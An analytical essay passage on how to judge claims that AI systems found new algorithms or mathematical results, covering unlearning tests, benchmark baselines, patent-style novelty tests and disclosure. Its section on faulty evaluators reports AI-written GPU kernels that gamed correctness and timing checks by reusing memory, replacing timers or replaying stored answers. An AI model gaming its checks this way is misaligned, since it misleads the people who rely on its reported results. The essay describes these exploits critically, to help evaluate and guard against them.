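A 1930 cutoff also removes almost everything an inventor of algorithms would need to know. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several models with more useful cutoffs. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT has twelve versions with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. The 2011 version's training data can't include any algorithm published since, unless later text leaked in. But the TiMaGPT models are only as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and that is far too small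 for serious programming. Nobody seems to have trained a model yet that has a clean cutoff and can also do interesting work.

### Deleting an algorithm from a model

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a test of whether AI systems can make discoveries. The experimenter would delete a known result, such as an algorithm, from a capable model, make sure that it is gone, and then ask the model to derive it again from what is left. The experimenter would then check the answer with a proof checker or hidden tests.

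Yang's example is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), which finds a pattern in a text. Suppose the pattern is ABABC and the text begins ABABAB. The first four letters match, but the fifth doesn't. A simple program would start again from the second letter of the text. But the last two letters matched, AB, are also the first two letters of the pattern, so KMP can continue from there without rereading earlier letters.

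Yang wants the deletion to cover the algorithm's name and code, every paraphrase, every building block that leads to the result, and every chain of reasoning from which the model could reconstruct it. This would make success more convincing, but it would also make the test harder than the original discovery, because Knuth, Morris and Pratt could use all the building blocks they knew. It isn't obvious where the deletion should stop, and Yang ran no experiments.

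In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget well-known algorithms. They chose 20 algorithms and three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and made a separate version of each model for each algorithm. They asked each version questions about its algorithm and used reinforcement learning to reward readable answers that revealed nothing about it. Afterwards, 90 to 96 percent of the answers to test questions revealed no knowledge of the algorithm.

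Each model then had 128 attempts at programming problems that it could solve within the time limit only with the missing algorithm or another equally fast one. It could run code, and a copy of the model commented on its failures. The table shows the success rates of two of the models for six of the algorithms, with no hint and with a step-by-step explanation in words.

| Algorithm | Purpose | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: no hint | with steps | Gemma-4-12B: no hint | with steps |
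|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | shortest code for a text | 94% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | shortest route in a network | 55% | 86% | 88% | 100% |
| Euclid | greatest common divisor | 37% | 87% | 37% | 67% |
| Moore's vote | item that makes up more than half of a list | 0% | 100% | 0% | 87% |
| KMP | pattern in a text | 0% | 56% | 0% | 86% |
| Strassen | matrix multiplication | 0% | 25% | 0% | 88% |

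Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models without hints. Moore's vote is the most striking failure because the program is so short. It goes through the list once with a candidate and a counter, adds one when the next item equals the candidate, subtracts one when it doesn't, and takes a new candidate whenever the counter is at zero. The models could write this program when someone explained it, but did not produce it without hints.

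Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, since any knowledge that survived the deletion would help, and some surely did. A model that no longer reveals an algorithm in its answers may still contain it, and a model without Dijkstra's algorithm still contains Prim's, which has almost the same structure. But deletion can also lower the rates by damaging the model. After the deletion of the Hungarian method, an algorithm for assigning workers to jobs, Gemma's score on general programming problems fell from 72 to 52 percent and its score on a mathematics contest from 82 to 53, so its failure to reinvent the method is weak evidence that it lacked the ability to invent it. The Qwen model also failed, though its scores fell much less.

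They also tried a much simpler test, leaving the models intact and only preventing them from writing the algorithm's name. The average success rate across four models fell by 23 percentage points. A model that works out a method from the problem shouldn't need to know its name, so many of the original successes probably depended on recalling a familiar answer by name.

These experiments provide evidence about small models in general, but not about any particular novelty claim. The same technique could test such a claim. If critics suspect that a system took its program from a certain paper, the system's makers could delete that paper's method from the model and run the system again. This would require access to the model, a specific paper to test, and a more reliable way of deleting knowledge from a model than anyone has now.

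### Problems that appeared after training

The easiest precaution is to use problems published after the model's training data ended. *InquiTree* (2026) compares AI agents on research questions from 30 papers, some published before each model's cutoff and some after, and finds that the agents do markedly worse on the later ones. This would be expected if recall had helped with the earlier papers, but the later questions may also have been harder. The publication date is also only a rough guide to when a model could have learned of a result, since many results circulate earlier as preprints and talks.

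Companies' stated cutoffs aren't always reliable, so some researchers check what a model knows. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), researchers gave five models the titles of ten papers from after the cutoff and asked what was in them. They found no sign of reliable recall, but note that this doesn't prove the models knew none of the papers. Ten papers is also a small sample. If a model knew one in ten of the later papers, there would be a 35 percent chance that a random sample of ten included none it knew.

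Testing models on recent problems is a good way to stop them from repeating answers, but it can't show that a method is new. A contest problem from last week can still call for Dijkstra's algorithm, and a model that recalls the algorithm will solve it. A newly stated problem may also have an answer that has been in print for decades, as the Erdős problems showed.

### Packing 26 circles

Once a company announces a record, everyone who tries to match it works under different conditions, because the record is now public. AlphaEvolve's result on packing circles has become a standard test for later program-evolution systems. The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives the successive records:

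| Source | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| Friedman, 2012 | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve, 2025 | 2.635983283 |

AlphaEvolve allows no overlap between circles, ShinkaEvolve allows overlaps of up to 0.0000001, and OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, allows ten times as much. Shrinking all 26 circles by OpenEvolve's tolerance would reduce the sum by 0.000026. ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is about 0.00012, which is too large to come from its more lenient check. But when two systems differ only in the fifth or sixth decimal place, the tolerance can decide which one appears to hold the record.

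Most of the later systems were given the score they had to reach. OpenEvolve's instructions to its language model, which *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reproduces, include AlphaEvolve's score of 2.635. They also include advice, for example that dense regions often form hexagonal patterns, that circles of different sizes use the space better, and that a perfectly symmetrical arrangement may not be the best. *SeaEvo* (2026) uses nearly the same text. The prompt in *Helix* (2026) also includes the score and suggests varying the circles' sizes. *CodeEvolve* (2025) sets AlphaEvolve's result, given to 16 decimal places, as the target to beat.

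A system that is given the score 2.635 learns that a packing this good exists and that a search stuck at 2.6 should try something else. It still has to find the 78 numbers that describe the packing, three for each circle. AlphaEvolve benefited from this kind of information when Georgiev and colleagues told it how small a Nikodym set could be. For the circle packing, though, it had only the older record of 2.634 to go by, so a later system that reaches 2.6358 with the target in its prompt has done something easier.

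The system in *EvoDuet* (2026) can search the web while it works. It searched for explicit coordinates or complete code for a packing with a sum near 2.6359. It also searched for the published arrangement with a sum of about 2.635977 "so the next program can use a verified solution directly". The results included a discussion page from OpenEvolve's code repository. This is a sensible way to get a good packing, but it makes a matching score very weak evidence that the system can discover packings.

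Even without web access or a target in the prompt, the language model may have learned the packing in training if its data extends past May 2025. It wouldn't have to remember the coordinates exactly, because once a program has a rough arrangement with the right circles touching, ordinary numerical optimisation can find the remaining digits. A search for copied numbers would not detect this kind of recall.

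A matching score doesn't prove copying either. If 2.63598 is close to the best possible sum, every good search should end up near it. The comparison would be more convincing with a number of circles for which nobody has published a good packing, because then the answer couldn't be in the prompt, on the web or in the training data.

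## Is the improvement real, and would a simpler search have found it?

Companies usually announce a machine-found program as the best so far, such as the fastest, the smallest or the closest to a known limit. If the evaluator that scored the program was faulty, or the baseline was weak, there may be no improvement to call new. If the company publishes only its successes, readers can't tell how often the system fails. A far simpler search might also have found an equally good program.

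### When the evaluator is wrong

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a start-up backed by the chip maker Nvidia, presented the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models and program evolution to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) compares these kernels with ordinary code in PyTorch, a library for building such models. In the company's own paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange called the released kernels a verified dataset.

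Sakana had promised speed-ups of up to 100 times, but one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of TechCrunch's report. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results, which should have made the company suspicious. Within days Sakana admitted that its system had found a "memory exploit" that avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, credits an outside user with spotting the exploit.

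*Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model to write GPU kernels, explains a fault of this kind in KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana had used to test its system. The evaluator ran a trusted reference program first, then the new program, which wrote its output to the same memory. Suppose the correct output is 3, 1, 4, 1. The reference program leaves these four numbers in memory. A faulty program that calculates only the first two overwrites 3 and 1 with the same values, and the evaluator finds all four numbers correct. The program seems to do the whole job in half the time. The researchers fixed this by running the new program first, before the memory held any correct answers.

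Lange and others later re-examined kernels of this kind and, according to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), showed that kernels could pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, as large as the largest in the original announcement. Some of these kernels hard-coded the right outputs for particular inputs. Researchers who use Sakana's kernels as a baseline now have reason to check them first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems and moved on to the next fastest if that kernel exploited the benchmark or merely called PyTorch's own routines.

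Other teams had similar trouble. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports an 18-fold speed-up that was entirely artificial, because the generated code used extra queues of work to distort the timing. In tests for *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, automatic checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent. These were the most common exploits:

| What the program did | Submissions |
|---|---|
| calculated with less precision than the task required | 259 |
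| replaced the timing functions so that they reported shorter times | 134 |
| moved work to where the timer didn't record it | 100 |
| stored the right answers during the correctness check and replayed them during timing | 67 |

A program that replays stored answers doesn't do the task, so it is false to claim it as a new and faster way of doing the task, even if nobody has written a program like it before. The programs with reduced precision are harder to judge because they do run faster, but they perform a less accurate calculation than the one asked for. *CANN Bench* (2026) sets a sensible rule that a program gets credit for speed only if the evaluator can check its output and confirm that the submitted program did the measured work.

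Noisy scores can also produce false records, even when the evaluator has no loophole. Suppose an evaluator tests 50 programs on 90 questions each, and every program would answer 40 percent correctly in the long run. Their scores will typically differ from 40 percent by about 5 points, and the best of the 50 will score about 52 percent by luck. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this effect in systems that design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions. The procedures with the best scores lost more than 10 percent in accuracy on the next year's questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost about 5 percent, and did better on the new questions than any of the designed procedures.

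### Five times faster than what?

A correct evaluator can still make a program look better than it is if the baseline is slow. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied OpenEvolve, the open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to 11 problems in computer systems design. One of them concerns language models made up of many smaller networks called experts. Each piece of text passes through only a few experts, and popular ones get extra copies. A program has to spread the copies over the GPUs so that no GPU has much more work than the others, and redo this whenever demand changes.

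| Program | Time to rebalance | Advantage of the evolved program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's public code | 540 ms | 146 times |
| Unpublished code from a leading AI lab | 19.6 ms | 5.3 times |
| Evolved program | 3.7 ms | |

All three programs balance the load about equally well. Cheng and colleagues claim a fivefold speed-up, though a summary table in the same paper gives only a twofold one. They happened to have access to the lab's unpublished code. Without it, they could have truthfully reported a program 146 times as fast as DeepSeek's, but most of that factor would have come from DeepSeek's program being slow, because it uses an ordinary Python loop to find the least busy GPU.

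The lab's code avoids the loop by dealing out the experts in a zigzag. Suppose there are two GPUs and eight experts with loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first GPU gets the 8, the second gets the 7 and the 6, the first gets the 5 and the 4, the second gets the 3 and the 2, and the first gets the 1, so each ends up with a load of 18. Strict alternation would have given 20 and 16. A program can compute the zigzag at once, without searching.

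The evolved program uses the same zigzag. Cheng and colleagues say OpenEvolve discovered it independently, because the lab's code is very unlikely to have been in the training data of the Gemini models it used. But the models could have picked up the idea elsewhere, since sports leagues often have teams choose players in this order, called a snake draft. The zigzag is therefore old, and only the faster program built on it could be new.

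The baselines elsewhere in the paper vary in strength. One problem is to save money by renting cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at any moment. The evolved program saved on average 7 percent more than the method in a prize-winning 2024 paper, which is a fair test. For scheduling database transactions, OpenEvolve reduced the total running time by 34 percent compared with a published algorithm. But that algorithm has to schedule transactions quickly and without knowing exactly what each one will read and write, while the evolved program had access to all the transactions in advance and could try each one in every position. Under the published algorithm's restrictions, OpenEvolve produced the same algorithm, which Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably learned in training.

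Google's own uses of AlphaEvolve raise a related problem. Novikov and colleagues compared the evolved programs with internal code that outsiders can't examine:

| Task | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | the rule already in use | 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources recovered |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | a rule designed by experts | 23 percent faster, 1 percent off total training time |
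| Running a model's attention step on GPUs | code already optimised by a compiler | 32 percent faster |
| An arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips | an already optimised design | unnecessary bits removed |

The evidence that these are improvements is good. Google tested the data-centre rule on data not used in the search and confirmed the gain after deployment, and experts checked that the attention code was correct for all possible inputs. But the baseline for the circuit was weaker than it looks, because Google's other design tools independently found the same saving at a later stage.

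The data-centre rule also shows how little such a comparison reveals about novelty. It gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. If both are 0.25, the score is −2.5. If c is 0.5 and m is 0.25, it is −3.25. The scheduler chooses the machine with the higher score, so it favours machines where the job takes equal shares of both. This makes it less likely that a machine runs out of one resource while the other sits idle. The rule did better than Google's previous one, but another company could have been using the same formula for years.

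### Asking 2,000 times

Gideoni and colleagues also tested whether program evolution needs to be so complicated. They took nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's white paper and allowed each method $20 per problem. The simplest method, repeated sampling, sends the same prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The other simple method, chained sampling, generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, and includes them in the next prompt. It does this for ten rounds and then starts again. It uses the programs' scores only to pick the best one at the end.

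AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. The Gemini models' training data ended in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's announcement, so the models can't have memorised its answers. These are the results for five of the nine problems:

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Chained sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
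| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Largest distance divided by smallest, 16 points (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

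Of the nine problems, repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and chained sampling did so on six. Chained sampling also beat the pre-AlphaEvolve records on four problems, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve on the same four. So if AlphaEvolve had never existed, someone with a short program and $20 per problem could have set new records on those four.

AlphaEvolve did better than both simple methods on the other five problems, by an enormous margin on the kissing number. This doesn't prove that evolution made the difference, since ShinkaEvolve also uses evolution and did even worse. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is also rough, because ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem.

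Novikov and colleagues tested their own system, AlphaEvolve, without evolution by giving the language model the same starting program every time. They also tested it without other parts, such as the background information in the prompt. The full system did better on both tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number, over three runs each. However, they plotted only a combined score, so we can't tell whether the system would still have set its records without evolution.

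The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Gideoni and colleagues expected repeated sampling to do badly on the kissing number, because a model's first answer rarely extends a known construction. Evolutionary search may be worth using on problems like this and add little on others, such as placing 16 points.

The way people set up the problem often mattered more than the search. ShinkaEvolve reached its circle-packing record in all three runs with its standard prompt, which includes expert advice, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Another of the nine problems, from Fourier analysis, asks for a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a formula with four terms. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the formula to allow eight terms, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482. The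 new formula lowered the number about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

### The problems that AlphaEvolve didn't improve

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. They report that it matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent, but they describe only the improvements. They say in their online material that they left out the matches "to avoid clutter".

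One of the highlights was the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is six in two dimensions and 12 in three, but unknown in 11. The best known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593, and mathematicians have proved that there can't be more than 868. Davis calculated that the extra sphere narrows the range of possible values by 0.36 percent. He doubted that this was very significant, and found the earlier record more interesting because it came out of a general study of symmetry.

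He also asked for the full list of problems. Without it, nobody could tell whether the team had tried the kissing number only in 11 dimensions or had also tried many others and failed. He wanted to know how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing each problem had taken, including the failures.

In November 2025 Georgiev and colleagues published much of this information. Their paper covers 67 problems, including those where AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known result. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives the totals, and they look somewhat different from the earlier shares:

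| | White paper, May 2025 | Paper of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | more than 50 | 67 |
| Improved | about 20% | 23 (34%) |
| Matched | about 75% | 36 (54%) |
| Fell short | about 5% | 8 (12%) |

The larger set has a higher share of both improvements and failures. Because people chose the problems, neither set's success rate can be expected to hold for other problems. Many of the matched results may also be impossible to improve.

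A public collection accompanies the paper, with some of the code, the prompts and a record of how the programs changed. The team evidently kept updating it, since *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, cites a version from July 2026. Georgiev and colleagues say preparation usually took up to a few hours per problem. They also examined costs, mostly on one problem about inequalities, where a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model didn't find the most elaborate constructions. This answers much of Davis's request, though it isn't a full account of time and computing for every problem.

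Four co-authors who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems concede that experts with more traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. One of them, Terence Tao, describes AlphaEvolve as a variant of more traditional optimisation tools in a blog post copied in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*. The speed impressed the team. Javier Gómez-Serrano, another co-author, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two for each without being experts in many of the fields.

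Leaving out failures weakens some claims more than others. An arrangement of 593 spheres is easy to check and remains correct however many other attempts failed, but a claim that AlphaEvolve is good at mathematics depends on how often it fails. If the scores are noisy, unreported failures also weaken individual results, because one success in 50 attempts may be luck.

### Less new, or only less impressive?

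A genuine record is arguably less new if $20 worth of repeated prompts would have produced it. Almost certainly nobody has ever written down the product of two random 50-digit numbers, but nobody would announce it as a discovery, because anyone who can multiply could have worked it out. The same seems true of a packing that a standard search finds. On this view, what people knew includes whatever their ordinary methods would readily have given them.

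A result isn't already known just because a search could reach it. Someone who multiplies two numbers knows beforehand that the method will give the answer, but nobody who started a search for a better packing of 26 circles knew that one existed. If every reachable result counted as known, AlphaDev's 17-instruction program would have been old before anyone had seen it. Patent law also treats novelty and obviousness separately, so an invention can be new and still fail to get a patent because it was obvious to a skilled person.

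An overnight run of AlphaEvolve in October 2025 shows that a result can be easy to obtain and still new. Quanta Magazine reports that five mathematicians wanted large values of a quantity related to the ways of shuffling a deck of cards, and AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code. The mathematicians noticed that the program simplified to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. This led them to large higher-dimensional cubes, which they had not been looking for, inside a structure studied for 50 years. A simpler search might have produced the same program, but the cubes would still have been new.

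"Simple search" is also a relative term. Gideoni and colleagues' methods are simple programs, but they rely on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a complex model. Their results show that evolution often adds little to a strong language model, but not how well an ordinary optimisation program would have done without one.

A result should still count as new even if it was easy to find, but the ease may undermine a claim about the system that found it. If chained sampling finds the same packing as AlphaEvolve, the packing was still unknown before, but it is no longer evidence that AlphaEvolve can discover things that simpler systems can't.

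Ease does make undiscovered prior work more likely. If a search costs $20, somebody may well have run it already without publishing the result, much as experts seem to have solved easy Erdős problems in passing. This risk is small for the kissing number, since specialists publish even small improvements, but much larger for a one-line scheduling rule, because companies have little reason to publish theirs.

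## What evidence should accompany a claim that a program is new?

A company that announces a machine-found program chooses what evidence to publish. An inventor who applies for a patent has less freedom, because an examiner searches for earlier documents and tests separately for novelty and obviousness. Patent offices don't grant patents on mathematical methods as such, so many machine-found algorithms could never be patented. But under these tests applicants have to state exactly what they consider new, which is often left vague in announcements of machine-found programs.

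### What a patent examiner would ask

Section 102 of the US patent statute bars patents on inventions that were available to the public before the application, whether through a patent, a publication, a sale or public use. Inventors have a year's grace for their own publications. Examiners look for a single earlier document that contains every element of the claim, either stated explicitly or necessarily present in what the document describes. Under Article 54 of the European Patent Convention, an invention isn't new if it was already available to the public in any country or language. Pommerenke's brief comment of 1961 would count as publicly available, while code that a company keeps to itself usually wouldn't.

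An examiner could split AlphaEvolve's claim about 4×4 matrices into three elements and compare each with earlier methods:

| Element | Strassen applied twice, 1969 | Waksman, 1970 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 48 multiplications | no (49) | yes (46) | yes (47) |
| Keeps the factors in order | yes | no | yes |
| Works for complex matrices | yes | yes | no |

No column has three yeses, so none of these methods refutes the claim. Without the middle row, Waksman's method would refute it. The earlier 48-product scheme that Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic mention in a footnote would probably have a yes in every row, if it is correct.

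Under Section 103, the examiner considers whether the differences from earlier work would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. For this test, the examiner may combine several documents, but has to explain why a skilled person would have combined them. European search reports mark a document X if it is a serious obstacle on its own, and Y if it becomes one in combination with another.

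In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results from an early version of its model Astra. One of them settles whether all groups (a kind of algebraic structure) are sofic, which roughly means that simpler groups can approximate them. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Neither paper contained the result, so it passes the novelty test. Both papers would probably get a Y. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary", which leaves the second test open.

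OpenAI announced that these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, then changed the wording after mathematicians objected. Another of the ten results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and Miller accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarising it. Comparing each element of the result with earlier work would have shown, before the announcement, that the argument was not new, even though the estimate can be.

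A combination of known parts isn't necessarily obvious. To judge obviousness, American courts also consider how long people had wanted a solution and whether others had failed to find one. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture used existing mathematical tools that apparently nobody had applied to this problem. Specialists had worked on the problem for 80 years, which is good evidence that the combination wasn't obvious.

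The patent test for obviousness is harder to apply when everyone has AI tools. European examiners assume that the skilled person knows all relevant earlier work and can run routine experiments. If prompting a language model for $20 counts as a routine experiment, the four AlphaEvolve records that chained sampling matched or beat were new but obvious.

### Choosing the problems in advance

A result is more convincing when researchers fix the problem, the budget and the method of checking before the system starts. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, did this with 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from the 652 problems still open on his site. He chose problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and the AI system must prove or disprove it.

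Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) settled none. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but they didn't count it because it cost $405 at Astra's real prices.

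With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled five of the 68 problems at least once. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000. Publishing only the cost of the successful attempts would make the results look very cheap.

Adamczewski and Bloom deal with the risk of an unknown earlier solution mainly by choosing open problems, which they say have no complete solution in the literature for a model to reproduce. But the same site had listed the ten Erdős problems of October 2025 as open when the literature already contained solutions. An overlooked solution is much less likely here, because specialists have given most of the 68 problems a great deal of attention. If someone solves a problem later, the researchers can leave it out when they test models trained after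 that date. They can't do this for a published solution that nobody has noticed. The system might not need to remember such a solution, because it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from up to 2022.

The repeated attempts are some indirect evidence against recall. Problem 126 is to find how many different prime numbers must divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of n numbers. For the set 1, 2, 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this number grows at least as fast as log n. Astra produced three different proofs of stronger bounds, which grow like n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). A model that had memorised one published proof would more likely have repeated it.

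None of this shows how new the ideas in the proofs are. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. They expect people will need some time to work out how Astra's proof for problem 571 relates to the substantial earlier work on that problem.

### Knuth's problem

In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), Donald Knuth describes how Claude Opus 4.6 solved part of a problem that came up while he was writing a volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. Knuth had been working on the problem for several weeks when his friend Filip Stappers gave it to Claude in Knuth's own words.

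The problem concerns points with three coordinates i, j and k, each a whole number from 0 to m − 1. A step raises one coordinate by 1, or returns it to 0 if it is already m − 1. The task is to find three round trips that each visit every point once and that together use every possible step exactly once. Knuth had solved the case m = 3, which has 27 points and 81 steps, and wanted a general method.

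After about an hour, Claude had a construction that worked for odd m. The rule for its first round trip depends on s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m:

- If s = 0, raise i if j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k.
- If s is between 0 and m − 1, raise k if i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j.
- If s = m − 1, raise k if i = 0, and otherwise raise j.

With m = 3, the coordinates of the point 0 2 2 add up to 4, so s = 4 mod 3 = 1. The rule therefore raises j, which leads to 0 0 2. There s = 2, so the rule raises k, which leads to 0 0 0. The path continues in this way through all 27 points.

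Stappers tested Claude's program for every odd m from 3 to 101 and found no failures. Knuth then proved that it always works, and Kim Morrison of the Lean community soon formalised his proof. The note also lists many of Claude's 31 attempts, including dead ends, and reports that Claude got stuck when Stappers asked it to continue with even m. Other people later solved the even case with help from newer models.

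Knuth had asked for this construction, and few people could judge its novelty better. He recognised a pattern in one of Claude's early attempts as a classical sequence that he had described in an earlier volume. But even he had missed a relevant paper from 2025, which Keston Aquino-Michaels found while working on the problem with AI agents. That paper doesn't solve the problem, so the claim that the construction is new still holds.

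Knuth calculated that exactly 760 constructions of the same general form work for all odd m, and someone else soon found one that is simpler to compute. Anyone who publishes one of the others could truthfully call it a new program, but it would add little unless it had a similar advantage.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts it released in October 2026 into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent. No one person could judge all of these results the way Knuth judged the solution to his own problem.

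Before the release, OpenAI consulted AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that companies search the literature for ideas related to those in a proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. This rule is sensible because it credits earlier authors without anyone having to determine whether the model recalled their work.

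It is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI searched for earlier results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* mentions protocols for revisions and citations, and a promise of better citations in future releases. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by AGMAI, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them. AGMAI describes its task on its website as advising on the release.

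The first outside reports were mixed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He found only seven noteworthy, and only one had a proof checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Besides withdrawing three manuscripts, OpenAI revised 14 others, in one case to correct an outdated citation. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted the Chilean mathematician Hector Pasten as saying that the manuscripts he had looked at were better at citing other authors.

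Most faults reported so far are errors in proofs rather than earlier publications of the same results. This is only weak evidence that the results are new, because specialists need time to read hundreds of manuscripts and usually look for errors first.

Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, because these questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't reply when *Scientific American* asked about this. If nobody had asked a question before, lists of open problems can't help to show that it was open. Its answer may also be new simply because nobody had wanted to know it.

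### What a formal proof leaves open

About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's collection came with a proof in Lean. The checker used for FrontierMath Erdős accepts a proof if it proves exactly the given statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's own check from start to finish. It does not test whether the result is new. Lean would accept a correct proof that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, even though that formula has long been known. It would reject a proof of n(n + 2)/2 because that formula is wrong.

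A proof that a program is correct doesn't show that the program is new. A formal proof that AlphaDev's sort3 always sorts correctly would be stronger evidence of correctness than any number of tests on a larger program, because it would cover every possible input. But a copy of sort3 with different register names would have an equally valid proof.

A formal proof settles correctness only for the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one people care about. When Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. In September, OpenAI published a paper with a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge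 found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If they did, anyone judging whether the method is new would have to compare both proofs with earlier work.

Lean can still help with a search for prior work. A formal statement specifies every condition the result needs, which makes it easier to tell whether an older theorem covers the result.

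### What to disclose

AGMAI's recommendations, which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, cover much of what readers need to judge a novelty claim. For programs, readers also need baselines and evaluators.

| What to disclose | Error it would catch |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and its setting, such as the number system or the permitted instructions | A claim that is true only under conditions that the announcement leaves out |
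| The searches made, with databases, search terms, dates and the closest earlier work | A published solution that nobody looked for |
| The specialists asked, and their answers | Prior work that uses different vocabulary or is known only within a field |
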